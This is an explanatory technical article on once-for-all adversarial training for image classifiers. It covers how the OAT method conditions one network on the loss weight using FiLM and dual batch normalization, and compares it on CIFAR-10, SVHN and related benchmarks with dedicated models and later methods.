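# Once-for-all adversarial training: choosing between robustness and accuracy after training

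## Why adversarial training fixes one balance of accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. Each training step searches for small changes to the training inputs that would make the classifier err, then trains it to label the changed inputs correctly. Classifiers trained this way resist attack far better than ordinary ones, but they usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. The balance between robustness and accuracy depends on numbers the developer chooses before training. Once-for-all adversarial training, a group of methods dating from 2020, instead trains a single network that users can shift towards accuracy or robustness without retraining it.

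Nearly all of this work concerns image classification. Many of the results below come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

### Adversarial examples and how to build one

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines it as a point x + δ that the classifier mislabels, where x is the original input and the size of the change δ is at most ε, the attack budget. For images, "size" usually means the largest change to any single pixel value, and a common budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

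Changes this small can do harm because there are so many of them. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker can raise every value with a positive weight by ε and lower every value with a negative weight by ε, which increases the sum by ε times the total absolute weight. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so shifts too small to notice individually can add up to a large change in the sum.

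A neural network is not a weighted sum, but its gradient gives similar guidance close to any particular image: it shows, pixel by pixel, which direction of change increases the classifier's loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

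L is the loss, θ the network's parameters, y the correct label and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel. The projection Π moves a pixel back to the limit if a step has carried it further than ε from its original value. With a budget ε of 8, a pixel that began at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack normally starts from a random point within the budget. PGD-n means PGD with n steps.

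PGD's reputation comes largely from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. However, PGD is a search, and its failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, therefore means little unless one names the attack. One of their adversarially trained networks had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, all with the same budget. Its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs classified correctly, was 87.3%.

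### Two numbers that set the balance

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

minimize over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ of size at most ε ]

Each training step handles the inner maximization by running a PGD attack on a batch of images, then handles the outer minimization by updating the parameters as if the attacked images were the training data. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies this update when PGD finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily. Clean accuracy dropped below the 95.2% that their wide network reached when they trained it only on unmodified images.

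This objective trains on attacked images alone. Many later methods mix in clean ones, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, write the general form as

(1 − λ) · clean loss + λ · attacked loss

The loss weight λ ranges from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (the min-max objective above). A developer has to choose λ before training, and Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who later wants slightly more accuracy or robustness has to retrain from scratch with a different λ.

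The attack budget ε matters as much. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks on clean images, on attacked images, and on an equal mix of both, at three values of ε.

| Attack budget | Clean accuracy: λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Robust accuracy: λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% | 90.13% | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.10% | 69.92% |
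| 4/255 | 92.20% | 88.27% | 86.54% | 0.08% | 55.60% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 92.20% | 84.72% | 79.57% | 0.00% | 37.56% | 41.93% |

At a budget of 8/255, the ordinary network misclassifies every attacked image. Half-and-half training raises robust accuracy to 37.56% but lowers clean accuracy by about 7.5 points. Training only on attacked images lowers clean accuracy by another 5.2 points and raises robust accuracy by just 4.4 more. A larger budget also lowers clean accuracy, by ten points between 2/255 and 8/255 when λ is 1. Robust accuracies in different rows are not comparable, because the test attack grows with the training attack.

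A third coefficient does a similar job in TRADES, a widely used alternative objective from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from an identity. A model fails on an attacked input either because it already misclassifies the clean input, or because it classifies the clean input correctly but a decision boundary lies within the attacker's reach. The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of failure:

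L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the network's prediction and x′ ranges over the inputs within the budget. The second term compares the prediction on the attacked image with the prediction on the clean image, not with the label, and so pushes the boundary away from the data. The coefficient β is the inverse of a parameter that Zhang and colleagues call λ, which is not the loss weight above. Since only the ratio of the two terms matters, β corresponds roughly to λ/(1 − λ) in the mixed loss: β = 1 weights the terms equally, and β = 5 gives the robustness term five sixths of the total. It too has one value per training run.

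### Why the two accuracies conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case where neither more data nor better optimization prevents adversarial training from lowering clean accuracy. Every input belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. One strong feature, with value +1 or −1, matches the class 95% of the time. Each of the other features is weak. It is random noise with standard deviation 1, shifted by a tiny amount η towards the correct class. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of 10,000 of them, with η = 0.03, has the right sign more than 99% of the time. A classifier should therefore rely on the average to get the highest clean accuracy.

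An attacker can leave the strong feature alone and move each weak one by 2η, here 0.06. The average of the weak features then points to the wrong class as reliably as it pointed to the correct one before. An attacked input whose strong feature is correct now looks exactly like a rare clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier must treat the two alike. Inputs with this appearance make up 5% of clean inputs and 95% of attacked ones, so each point of clean accuracy that the classifier gives up can add at most 19 points of robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove this bound for any classifier on this task. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. Using the strong feature alone gives 95% on both.

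Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that standard image datasets contain many "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but break under small perturbations and mean nothing to people. In one experiment, they labelled adversarial images with the class the attack had targeted, so that only the non-robust features matched the label. Networks trained on these apparently mislabelled images could still classify ordinary ones. Adversarial training makes a network stop relying on these features, so it loses some clean accuracy.

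This explanation is probably incomplete. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes adversarial examples that use no predictive features and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. In principle, a network could lose these blind spots without losing anything useful, so some of the accuracy loss from adversarial training today may be avoidable. Network size also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

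The size of the conflict also depends on the data. When Zhang and colleagues varied β fiftyfold on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy stayed between 99.16% and 99.41%. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can even raise clean accuracy when training images are scarce, most visibly on MNIST, because the attacked images serve as extra training data. The benefit shrinks as the training set grows and eventually becomes a loss.

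### What it costs to trace a trade-off curve

A dedicated model is a network trained for one fixed loss weight or attack budget. It has a single operating point, its pair of clean and robust accuracies. The operating points of several dedicated models, trained with different values of λ, ε or β, form a trade-off curve.

Zhang and colleagues traced such a curve for TRADES on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β, testing each against PGD-20 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Clean accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy 26.53% at β = 0.1, compared with 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. The trade-off varies greatly along the curve. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 added 11.2 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy, whereas raising it from 4 to 5 added only 0.4 points and lost 1.2. A developer who trains only one model, at β = 5, cannot see that the last increase in β lost more clean accuracy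 than it added in robust accuracy.

Tracing the trade-off curve takes a lot of computation because each point requires training a separate network. PGD-7 needs seven forward and backward passes through the network to attack each batch, before the one pass that updates the parameters. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, so a curve with ten points takes as long as a hundred or more ordinary training runs. Switching between the points in use also requires storing all ten networks. Varying the perturbation budget as well as the loss weight multiplies the number of networks.

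Using attacks that need less computation helps only up to a point. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against one-step FGSM attacks with a large perturbation budget learned to handle those attacks but had no robustness against PGD. Later one-step methods have reduced the problem, but Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, still name heavy computation and the loss of clean accuracy as the two longstanding difficulties of adversarial training.

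### Learning the whole curve with one model

Training a separate model from scratch for each point on a trade-off curve repeats most of the work, because models at neighbouring points solve nearly the same problem. *You Only Train Once* (Dosovitskiy and Djolonga) proposed a way to avoid this repetition for any loss that is a weighted sum of terms. *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* (Dosovitskiy, 2020) describes a procedure that draws random loss coefficients for each training example, feeds them into the network through a small side network, and computes the loss with the same coefficients. The network learns to match its behaviour to the coefficients, so the user can select a behaviour after training by entering them. In image compression, one such model covered a range of file sizes and picture qualities that had previously required separate models.

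In *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020) trained a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. It takes a preference vector, which lists the importance of each loss, and returns all the weights of the network that does the task. The goal is to learn the Pareto front, the set of solutions where no loss can be reduced without increasing another. Learning the whole front took roughly as long as learning one point on it, although a plain hypernetwork grows in proportion to the network whose weights it produces. Navon and colleagues also note that minimizing a weighted sum can reach only the convex parts of a front. The mixed loss is a weighted sum, so some balances of clean and attacked loss may be unreachable at any value of λ, whether one model is trained or many.

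In the same year, Wang, Chen and colleagues applied loss-conditional training to adversarial robustness with OAT, which trains a single network that takes the loss weight λ as an input.

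## OAT: one network conditioned on the loss weight

Once-for-all adversarial training (OAT) varies the loss weight λ from one image to the next during training and lets the user set it afterwards. Wang and colleagues had applications such as self-driving in mind, where a vehicle could favour accuracy in familiar surroundings and robustness where more caution is needed.

### One training step

A single step of OAT runs as follows:

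1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. For each image, draw a value of λ from the set {0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1}, independently and with equal probability.
3. Set the network to that image's λ and run a PGD attack on the image.
4. At the same λ, compute the network's loss on the clean image and on the attacked one.
5. Weight the two losses by 1 − λ and λ, average the results over the batch, and update the network's parameters.

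For one image x with label y, the loss is

(1 − λ) · L(f(x, λ; θ), y) + λ · max L(f(x + δ, λ; θ), y)

where the maximum is over all changes δ within the attack budget. The difference from the ordinary mixed loss is that λ now appears twice, as the weight on the two terms and as a second input to the network f. The parameters θ are the same for every value. The attack, however, has to use the image's own λ, because the network computes a different function at each setting and a change that fools it at 0.1 may not fool it at 1.

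Nothing in this procedure forces the network to use λ. If it ignored λ, it would minimize the average of the six mixed losses. Because the six values of λ average 1/3, this is the same as ordinary adversarial training with λ fixed at 1/3. Changing λ after training would then have no effect. The network can only get below that average loss by behaving differently at different values of λ.

At the opposite extreme, a network flexible enough to hold a separate classifier for each value would minimize the average by minimizing each of the six losses separately, and so match six dedicated models. A real network shares nearly all its weights between settings and falls somewhere between these extremes, but we can only find out where by experiment.

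Wang and colleagues compare OAT with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. Dropout in effect trains a huge family of smaller networks with shared weights. OAT also trains a family with shared weights, but its members differ in the loss they minimize rather than in their architecture. After training, a dropout network behaves roughly like an average of its family, while OAT lets the user pick one member.

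### From a number to channel scales and shifts

Wang and colleagues give the network each value of λ as a vector of 128 numbers, although a plain number would be simpler. They generate a random orthogonal matrix, whose columns are at right angles to one another, and assign its first column to λ = 0, its second to λ = 0.1, and so on through the λ values used in training.

OAT's best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.53% with a plain number, 93.16% with vectors of length 16 and 93.68% with vectors of length 128. The advantage of the vectors may be smaller than it looks. Another comparison in the same appendix lists OAT's best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 93.1%, although length 128 is the default for all experiments. Two runs of what seems to be the same design therefore differ by about as much as the plain number differs from the vectors.

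The vector then has to influence the computation. At each layer, an image classifier of this type represents the image as a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers that records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. OAT adjusts the channels with feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), a technique that other researchers had developed for answering questions about pictures:

FiLM(h_c) = γ_c · h_c + β_c, with γ = g₁(λ) and β = g₂(λ)

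Here h_c is channel c, γ_c is a scale and β_c is a shift (not the TRADES coefficient β). Every number in the channel gets the same scale and shift. The functions g₁ and g₂ are small two-layer networks that take the vector for λ and return one scale and one shift per channel. OAT applies FiLM after every batch normalization layer, a standard component that brings each channel to a common mean and spread. Training adjusts g₁ and g₂ together with the rest of the network.

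For example, a channel might respond to a non-robust feature. At λ = 0, using the feature lowers the loss, so g₁ might return a scale of 1. At λ = 1, using it raises the loss, so g₁ might return a scale close to 0, which nearly removes the channel from later layers. The filters that detect the feature are the same in both cases.

Since γ and β depend on λ and not on the image, a user who has chosen a value of λ can compute them once. Batch normalization also ends by scaling and shifting each channel, so the user can merge the two operations and discard g₁ and g₂. At any fixed λ, OAT is therefore equivalent to an ordinary network of the original size. Any two nonzero values of λ share every filter and differ only in a few thousand scales and shifts. λ = 0 also has its own batch normalization layers. Without them, OAT tends to fit only clean or only attacked images.

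OAT's adjustable control takes more memory. In *FLOAT*, Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues (2023) compared OAT with their own method, which has no FiLM layers. At one byte per parameter, ResNet34, which both groups used for CIFAR-10, needed 31.4 MB of storage with OAT and 21.28 MB with FLOAT. The extra arithmetic per image was under 2%, but they point out that additional layers can slow a network by more than this suggests, because hardware has to process layers one after another.

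### How far one network can move

Wang and colleagues tested OAT on three image datasets, SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, and STL-10 (fewer training images but higher resolution), using a different network for each. In both training and testing, they attacked with PGD-7 at a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, which is a fairly lenient test. They also trained dedicated models for comparison. In every experiment, they tried three learning rates and reported the best result.

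On SVHN, a single OAT network had a clean accuracy of 94.43% and a robust accuracy of 62.16% at its most robust setting, and 97.07% and 37.32% at its most accurate setting. Switching from the first setting to the second gains 2.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 24.8 points of robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe OAT's trade-off curves on all three image sets as very close to those of the dedicated models, and in places better.

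While the paper was under review, they supplied exact figures for CIFAR-10, which allow a closer comparison. The table shows eight of the twelve settings they measured.

| λ | In OAT's training set? | Dedicated models: clean | Dedicated models: robust | OAT: clean | OAT: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 94.83% | 1.12% | 93.12% | 17.54% |
| 0.1 | yes | 91.81% | 47.10% | 89.82% | 50.21% |
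| 0.15 | no | 89.47% | 47.41% | 89.57% | 50.33% |
| 0.2 | yes | 88.17% | 48.25% | 89.28% | 50.76% |
| 0.4 | yes | 86.90% | 51.99% | 88.88% | 50.86% |
| 0.5 | no | 86.88% | 53.17% | 88.53% | 51.05% |
| 0.7 | no | 86.68% | 53.35% | 88.32% | 51.64% |
| 1 | yes | 86.57% | 53.52% | 88.04% | 51.91% |

OAT does best in the middle of the range. At λ = 0.2 it beats the dedicated model by 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points of robust accuracy. At λ = 1 its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher, but its robust accuracy is 1.6 points lower. At λ = 0 the OAT network still resists some attacks, presumably because its filters were also trained on attacked images, but this lowers its clean accuracy to 1.7 points below the dedicated model's.

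However, users care about the clean and robust accuracy they get, not which λ produced it. At about 89.5% clean accuracy, OAT is better, with 50.33% robust accuracy against 47.41% for the dedicated model. For users who need at least 91% clean accuracy, OAT is much worse. Its only setting in the table that qualifies is λ = 0, with 17.54% robust accuracy, while the dedicated model with λ = 0.1 has 47.10%. Several dedicated models also reach 53% robust accuracy, which none of the OAT settings do.

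Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, OAT's clean accuracy changes by only 1.8 points and its robust accuracy by 1.7, compared with 5.2 and 6.4 points for the dedicated models. Most of the control that OAT gives on CIFAR-10 thus comes from switching between zero and nonzero λ, and varying λ above zero makes a fine adjustment. Channel scales and shifts alone may be unable to reproduce all the differences between separately trained networks.

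Wang and colleagues also computed how sensitive the clean loss is to each pixel. As λ rises, maps of this sensitivity look more like the original photograph, a property that researchers associate with robust networks. This suggests that λ changes which features the network relies on, not just how confident it is. The evidence is a visual comparison of sample images, without a numerical measure.

### Values of λ that training left out

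A continuous control would be more useful than one with six positions, so Wang and colleagues tested OAT on SVHN at loss weights not used in training: 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. OAT's results were similar to or better than those of a dedicated model trained for each weight.

It is not obvious how this can work, because the encoding contains no information about the order of the values or the gaps between them. Its vectors are at right angles to one another and of equal length, so they are all the same distance apart. The vector for 0.1 is as far from the vector for 0.2 as it is from the vector for 1. Wang and colleagues also define the encoding only for values on the training list. The number 0.15 is not on that list, and they do not explain in the paper or its appendix which vector represents it.

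A new random column of the matrix would be a poor choice, because g₁ and g₂ were not trained on it. It would make more sense to encode λ as a plain number, with some loss of accuracy, or to blend the vectors of neighbouring values, for instance by averaging those for 0.1 and 0.2. Small networks such as g₁ and g₂ respond gradually to gradual changes in their input, so a blended vector should usually produce intermediate scales and shifts.

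The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with blending or something like it. At each of the six unseen values, both accuracies lie between those at the nearest trained values on either side. Unrelated random vectors would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

A later paper, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026), avoids the question by encoding its setting with sines and cosines, so that every value has a vector and nearby values have similar vectors.

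On CIFAR-10, a network could have passed this test without interpolating, because the accuracies change so little between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1. A network that rounded each unseen value to a neighbouring trained value could have come within 0.4 points of every reported figure. The interval between 0 and 0.1 would be a harder test, since robust accuracy changes by almost 33 points there, but none of the six values falls inside it.

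### Objections from the reviewers

Four reviewers assessed Wang and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. All four thought the problem was worth solving, but two questioned how new the solution was. The first reviewer said the key techniques all came from other papers, FiLM from one and the split normalization layers from another. The fourth found the method very similar to an ensemble, a group of models used together, except that the models share their filters.

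Wang and colleagues answered that both techniques already existed and that they claimed no credit for them. They considered the problem itself new, along with the idea of drawing a value of λ with each image. Their claim about the problem is stronger, because Dosovitskiy and Djolonga had already described the same way of drawing coefficients in April 2020. Wang and colleagues cite a related paper on style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, but they don't cite Dosovitskiy and Djolonga's general formulation.

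In earlier applications of loss-conditional training, such as image compression, changing the coefficients changes only how much each term of the loss counts. In OAT it also changes the attacked images, because the attack depends on how the network behaves at the current λ. The finding that loss-conditional training works well only with separate normalization layers for clean and attacked images is also specific to this setting.

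The first reviewer also wanted a theoretical argument for why six values of λ, drawn with equal probability, should give a good picture of the whole trade-off. The published paper offers only experiments on this point. Two years later, *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off* (Kundu, Pedram and colleagues, 2022) still listed a theoretical basis for conditional learning as future work. The ideal case, in which a network has room for a separate classifier at each value of λ, is weak evidence about a network that can only rescale and shift its channels.

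The fourth reviewer objected mainly to the shape of the curves, in which robust accuracy hardly changes over much of the range and then drops suddenly once clean accuracy passes a certain level. The reviewer concluded that OAT had "simply put together different subnetworks" without really dealing with the trade-off. Wang and colleagues replied that their curves follow those of the dedicated models, and that a collection of subnetworks would not handle unseen values of the loss weight.

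Both sides are partly right. The dedicated models on CIFAR-10 show an even larger jump, from 1.12% robust accuracy at λ = 0 to 47.10% at λ = 0.1, so some of the unevenness comes from the mixed loss and would appear with any method that uses it. Even a small share of attacked images in the loss makes a network fairly robust. But above λ = 0.1, OAT's results vary much less than those of the dedicated models. With so little variation to reproduce, its success with unseen values of λ is weak evidence. Kundu and colleagues, who saw the same sudden drop in OAT and in their own method, attribute it to the switch from one set of normalization layers to the other.

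Some of the criticism led to changes in the paper. The fourth reviewer had pointed out that the formula for adversarial training lacked the minimization over the network's parameters, and that testing with the same attack used in training was too weak. The published formula includes the minimization, and the main text reports tests with three further attacks on SVHN, among them PGD-20. The reviewer raised the paper's score but still considered the general formula imprecise, and the conference accepted the paper with a request to make it precise. The equation for OAT in the final version is still imprecise, because it sets the loss of a single example equal to an average over all examples and all values of λ. The training procedure makes the meaning clear, and the error does not affect the results.

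### How much the choice of training values matters

A developer using OAT must choose a set of λ values for training rather than a single one. Wang and colleagues found that the choice of set made little difference. On SVHN, they compared their default set with a denser one that also contained 0.6 and 0.8. The two networks performed almost identically, with slightly higher clean accuracy for the default set and slightly higher robust accuracy for the denser one. One would expect this, because λ averages 0.33 over the default set and 0.43 over the denser set, so the denser set gives attacked images more weight overall. Drawing λ from the whole interval between 0 and 1 changed both accuracies by at most 0.2 points, though training took 10% more passes through the data.

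These comparisons cover a narrow range of choices. The denser set contains every value in the default set, including 0, 1 and the four small values between them. A developer without this experience might well choose evenly spaced values, or only three or four values.

Kundu and colleagues trained OAT on CIFAR-10 with different sets of λ values and tested each network at λ = 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1. Depending on the set used in training, clean accuracy varied by up to 11.03 points and robust accuracy by up to 21.97 points. With some sets, the network had no robustness at λ = 0. The group has a competing method, which needs only the values 0 and 1 in training. However, Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Supplementary of FLOAT* that they based their OAT experiments on the official code and its recommended encoding and sampling scheme.

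The 22-point difference in robust accuracy is probably less worrying than the variation in clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 results above, OAT had 17.54% robust accuracy at λ = 0, so a network that lost all its robustness at that setting would account for most of the difference. A user who chooses λ = 0 wants clean accuracy and has no reason to count on robustness. But with the default training set, moving λ from 1 to 0 raises clean accuracy by only 5.1 points. A poor choice of training values can therefore lower clean accuracy by twice as much as the user can raise it by changing λ.

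Part of the variation may come from testing at weights not used in training. A network trained without 0.2 or 0.7 has to interpolate at those values, and over wider gaps than in the SVHN experiment. If this explains some of the variation, the good results with unseen weights depend on training with weights that cover the range well, particularly at its lower end.

For a new image set or network, a developer cannot know in advance which training values will work. Kundu and colleagues conclude that finding them takes either prior expertise or a search that takes a lot of computation. They found that one pass through the training data took slightly longer with OAT than with ordinary adversarial training, and that the time grew as they added values to the set. Trying five sets of values would therefore take at least as much computation as training five dedicated models, although the developer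 would still have only one network to store.

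## Separate normalization layers for clean and attacked images

OAT's separate batch normalization layers for λ = 0 come from earlier work on image recognition. Researchers there attributed the need for separate layers to a difference between the statistics of clean and attacked images, but later experiments suggest that this explanation is at best partly right.

### One set of statistics for two kinds of image

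Batch normalization treats each channel of a layer separately. For a value h in the channel, it computes

BN(h) = γ · (h − μ) / σ + β

The statistics μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. The scale γ and shift β are learned parameters like those in FiLM, except that they do not depend on λ. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. The layer keeps a running average of each, and after training it uses these averages for every image, so the prediction for one image does not depend on the others in its batch.

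Stored averages can fit badly if they combine clean and attacked images. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, but mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on attacked ones. In an equal mixture, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 1.66. Normalizing with these values gives the channel a mean of about −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6 on clean images, and a mean of about 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2 on attacked ones. Later layers then have to process two differently scaled versions of the same channel.

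Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, proposed that something similar happens in adversarial training. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and an attack budget of 16/255. A network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images reached 20.9% robust accuracy under PGD-2000. Training on only attacked images raised this to 39.2%. Their "two-domain hypothesis" is that clean and attacked images come from different distributions, and that batch normalization cannot estimate good statistics for the mixture.

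One test network had separate normalization layers for clean and attacked images but used the same filters for both. Its robust accuracy was 38.3% with the layers for attacked images. With the layers for clean images, its clean accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 78.9% for an ordinary network. Both results were within one percentage point of those of a model dedicated to that kind of image.

The split layers came from AdvProp (2020), which uses attacked images as extra training data to raise clean accuracy. AdvProp needs only the clean layers after training. Xie and Yuille showed that the layers for attacked images were also worth keeping for their robustness, and OAT lets the user switch between the two sets.

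Xie and Yuille also noted that a single set of layers was enough on ImageNet at a budget of 8/255, and that other researchers had found the same on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. OAT's experiments use small datasets and a budget of 8/255, so by this account OAT should not have needed separate layers.

### What the split does in OAT

Wang and colleagues first built OAT with ordinary batch normalization, but its accuracy on both clean and attacked images fell well short of that of dedicated models. To find out why, they trained separate networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0 and 1 and plotted the stored mean and variance of all 512 channels in the last normalization layer. The values for λ = 0 differed clearly even from those for λ = 0.1, while the values for all nonzero λ largely overlapped. They therefore had OAT use "clean" normalization layers when λ = 0 and "adversarial" ones for every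 other value, both in training and in use.

These names are slightly misleading because OAT chooses the layer by λ, rather than by the type of image as Xie and Yuille do. When OAT trains at λ = 0.4, both the clean image and its attacked version pass through the adversarial layers. Those layers still handle a mixture, which should cause trouble under the two-domain hypothesis.

The split still makes a large difference. On SVHN with a single set of layers, robust accuracy stayed between 61.81% and 62.62% as λ went from 0.1 to 1, and clean accuracy stayed below 94%. The network had learned to handle attacked images, and changing λ had almost no effect. With two sets, clean accuracy reached 97.07% at the most accurate setting.

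An experiment in the appendix narrows down the cause. Wang and colleagues trained OAT on CIFAR-10 with a single set of layers but without λ = 0, using only 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1. Both accuracies were then within half a point of those of the dedicated models. The highest clean accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.1% for OAT with two sets of layers.

Wang and colleagues present the lower maximum as a reason to prefer two sets. But for many users, the simpler network may be better. Its 91.5% accuracy was presumably measured at λ = 0.1, where its robust accuracy should be close to the dedicated model's, at about 47%. OAT with two sets exceeds 91% only at λ = 0, where it loses most of that robustness.

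### Separate subnetworks or one adjustable network

Under the routing rule, a λ of 0.001 uses the adversarial layers and a λ of 0 uses the clean ones, so the network's behaviour changes abruptly when λ reaches 0. OAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops by almost 33 points at this switch. FLOAT, the subject of the next section, also switches between layers, but lets the user move the point at which this happens.

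Against this background, one reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues complained that OAT merely joins different subnetworks. The experiment without λ = 0 is evidence against this for nonzero λ. In that experiment, a single network with one set of normalization layers closely matched the dedicated models, so FiLM can tune a network and not just select one. The complaint is fairer about λ = 0, because adding that setting requires a second set of layers and seems to narrow the range of the first.

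The two "subnetworks" still share nearly all their weights, since normalization layers usually hold no more than 1% of a network's parameters. Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on attacked images and retrained just its normalization layers on clean ones, which raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. But when they retrained the normalization layers of an ordinary network on attacked images, its robust accuracy was still 0%. Filters from adversarial training can handle both clean and attacked images, so a network can have two very different modes with one set of filters.

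*Linearizing Models for Efficient yet Robust Private Inference* (Sarkar, Kundu and Beerel, 2024) describes RLNet, a model with only two modes, normal and adversarial, that differ only in their normalization layers. It has no FiLM layers. RLNet is meant for private inference, in which a server runs a network on a customer's encrypted data. Encryption makes one common operation, setting negative values to zero, extremely slow, so RLNet omits most of these operations.

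With all its slow operations in place, RLNet reached 95.88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its normal mode and 51.18% robust accuracy under PGD-7 in its adversarial mode. With about one eleventh of those operations left, the figures were 93.71% and 44.95%. The full version beat an ordinary network by 0.65 points of clean accuracy and an adversarially trained one by 2.68 points of robust accuracy. OAT's best clean and robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 93.12% and 51.91%. The comparison is rough, because the two methods use different networks and RLNet also trains on artificially varied images, but it suggests that FiLM adds little at the two ends of OAT's range and that its contribution is the settings in between.

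### Blending the two layers instead of switching

Blending the normalization layers is another way to get intermediate settings. *Efficient Split-Mix Federated Learning for On-Demand and In-Situ Customization* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with OAT, does this for federated learning, where many devices train a model together and send a server their model parameters but not their data. Split-Mix trains several narrow networks, which a device can combine into a wider one, and gives each of them two sets of normalization layers. Clean images always go through one set and attacked images through the other, and both kinds of image have equal weight in the loss.

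No intermediate setting plays any part in training. Afterwards, the user picks a number s between 0 and 1, and every normalization layer computes

(1 − s) · BN_clean(h) + s · BN_attacked(h)

Blending the two layers adds almost no computation. With fixed statistics, each layer multiplies a channel by γ/σ and adds a constant, so a blend of them also multiplies the channel by one number and adds another. If the clean layer multiplies a channel by 1 and the attacked layer multiplies it by 0.2, the blend at s = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.6. As with FiLM, the user can compute these numbers once.

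Hong and colleagues tested the method with PGD-7 at a budget of 8/255, at five values of s. Its trade-off curve was smoother than that of a federated version of OAT, and better than that of federated models trained separately for six loss weights. The comparison with OAT is weak evidence, because OAT's adversarial training failed to converge in some of these experiments. Hong and colleagues attribute this to OAT's conditional layers and its use of different objectives on different devices. Neither problem is much evidence about how OAT performs on a single machine, where they did not compare the two methods. Their results do show that the jump is avoidable, because a network with separate clean and attacked layers can have useful settings between the two, even though it never trained at those settings.

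### Whether the statistics are the reason

Two groups have tested the parts of dual batch normalization separately to see which one matters. A second set of layers gives each channel a second γ and β as well as a second μ and σ, but Xie and Yuille's explanation concerns only μ and σ.

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained networks on ImageNet with shared normalization statistics but separate scales and shifts for clean and attacked images. Robust accuracy was over 34%, matching full dual batch normalization. It fell almost to zero when the scales and shifts were also shared.

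Rebuffi and colleagues also tried layer normalization and group normalization, which compute the mean and standard deviation from each image alone, so there is no mixture to estimate. Under the two-domain hypothesis, one set of layers should therefore be enough. But these networks also lost their robustness unless they had separate scales and shifts. Xie and Yuille had reported the opposite for group normalization, with 39.0% robust accuracy from a single set. Rebuffi and colleagues attributed the difference to the attack. Xie and Yuille's attacker had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues' attacker could make it predict any wrong class, which is easier.

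Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), not the group behind TRADES, ran the fuller experiment in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with equal weight on clean and attacked images, giving the two kinds of image separate statistics, separate scales and shifts, both, or neither. They tested the networks with PGD-10 and AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks that needs no tuning.

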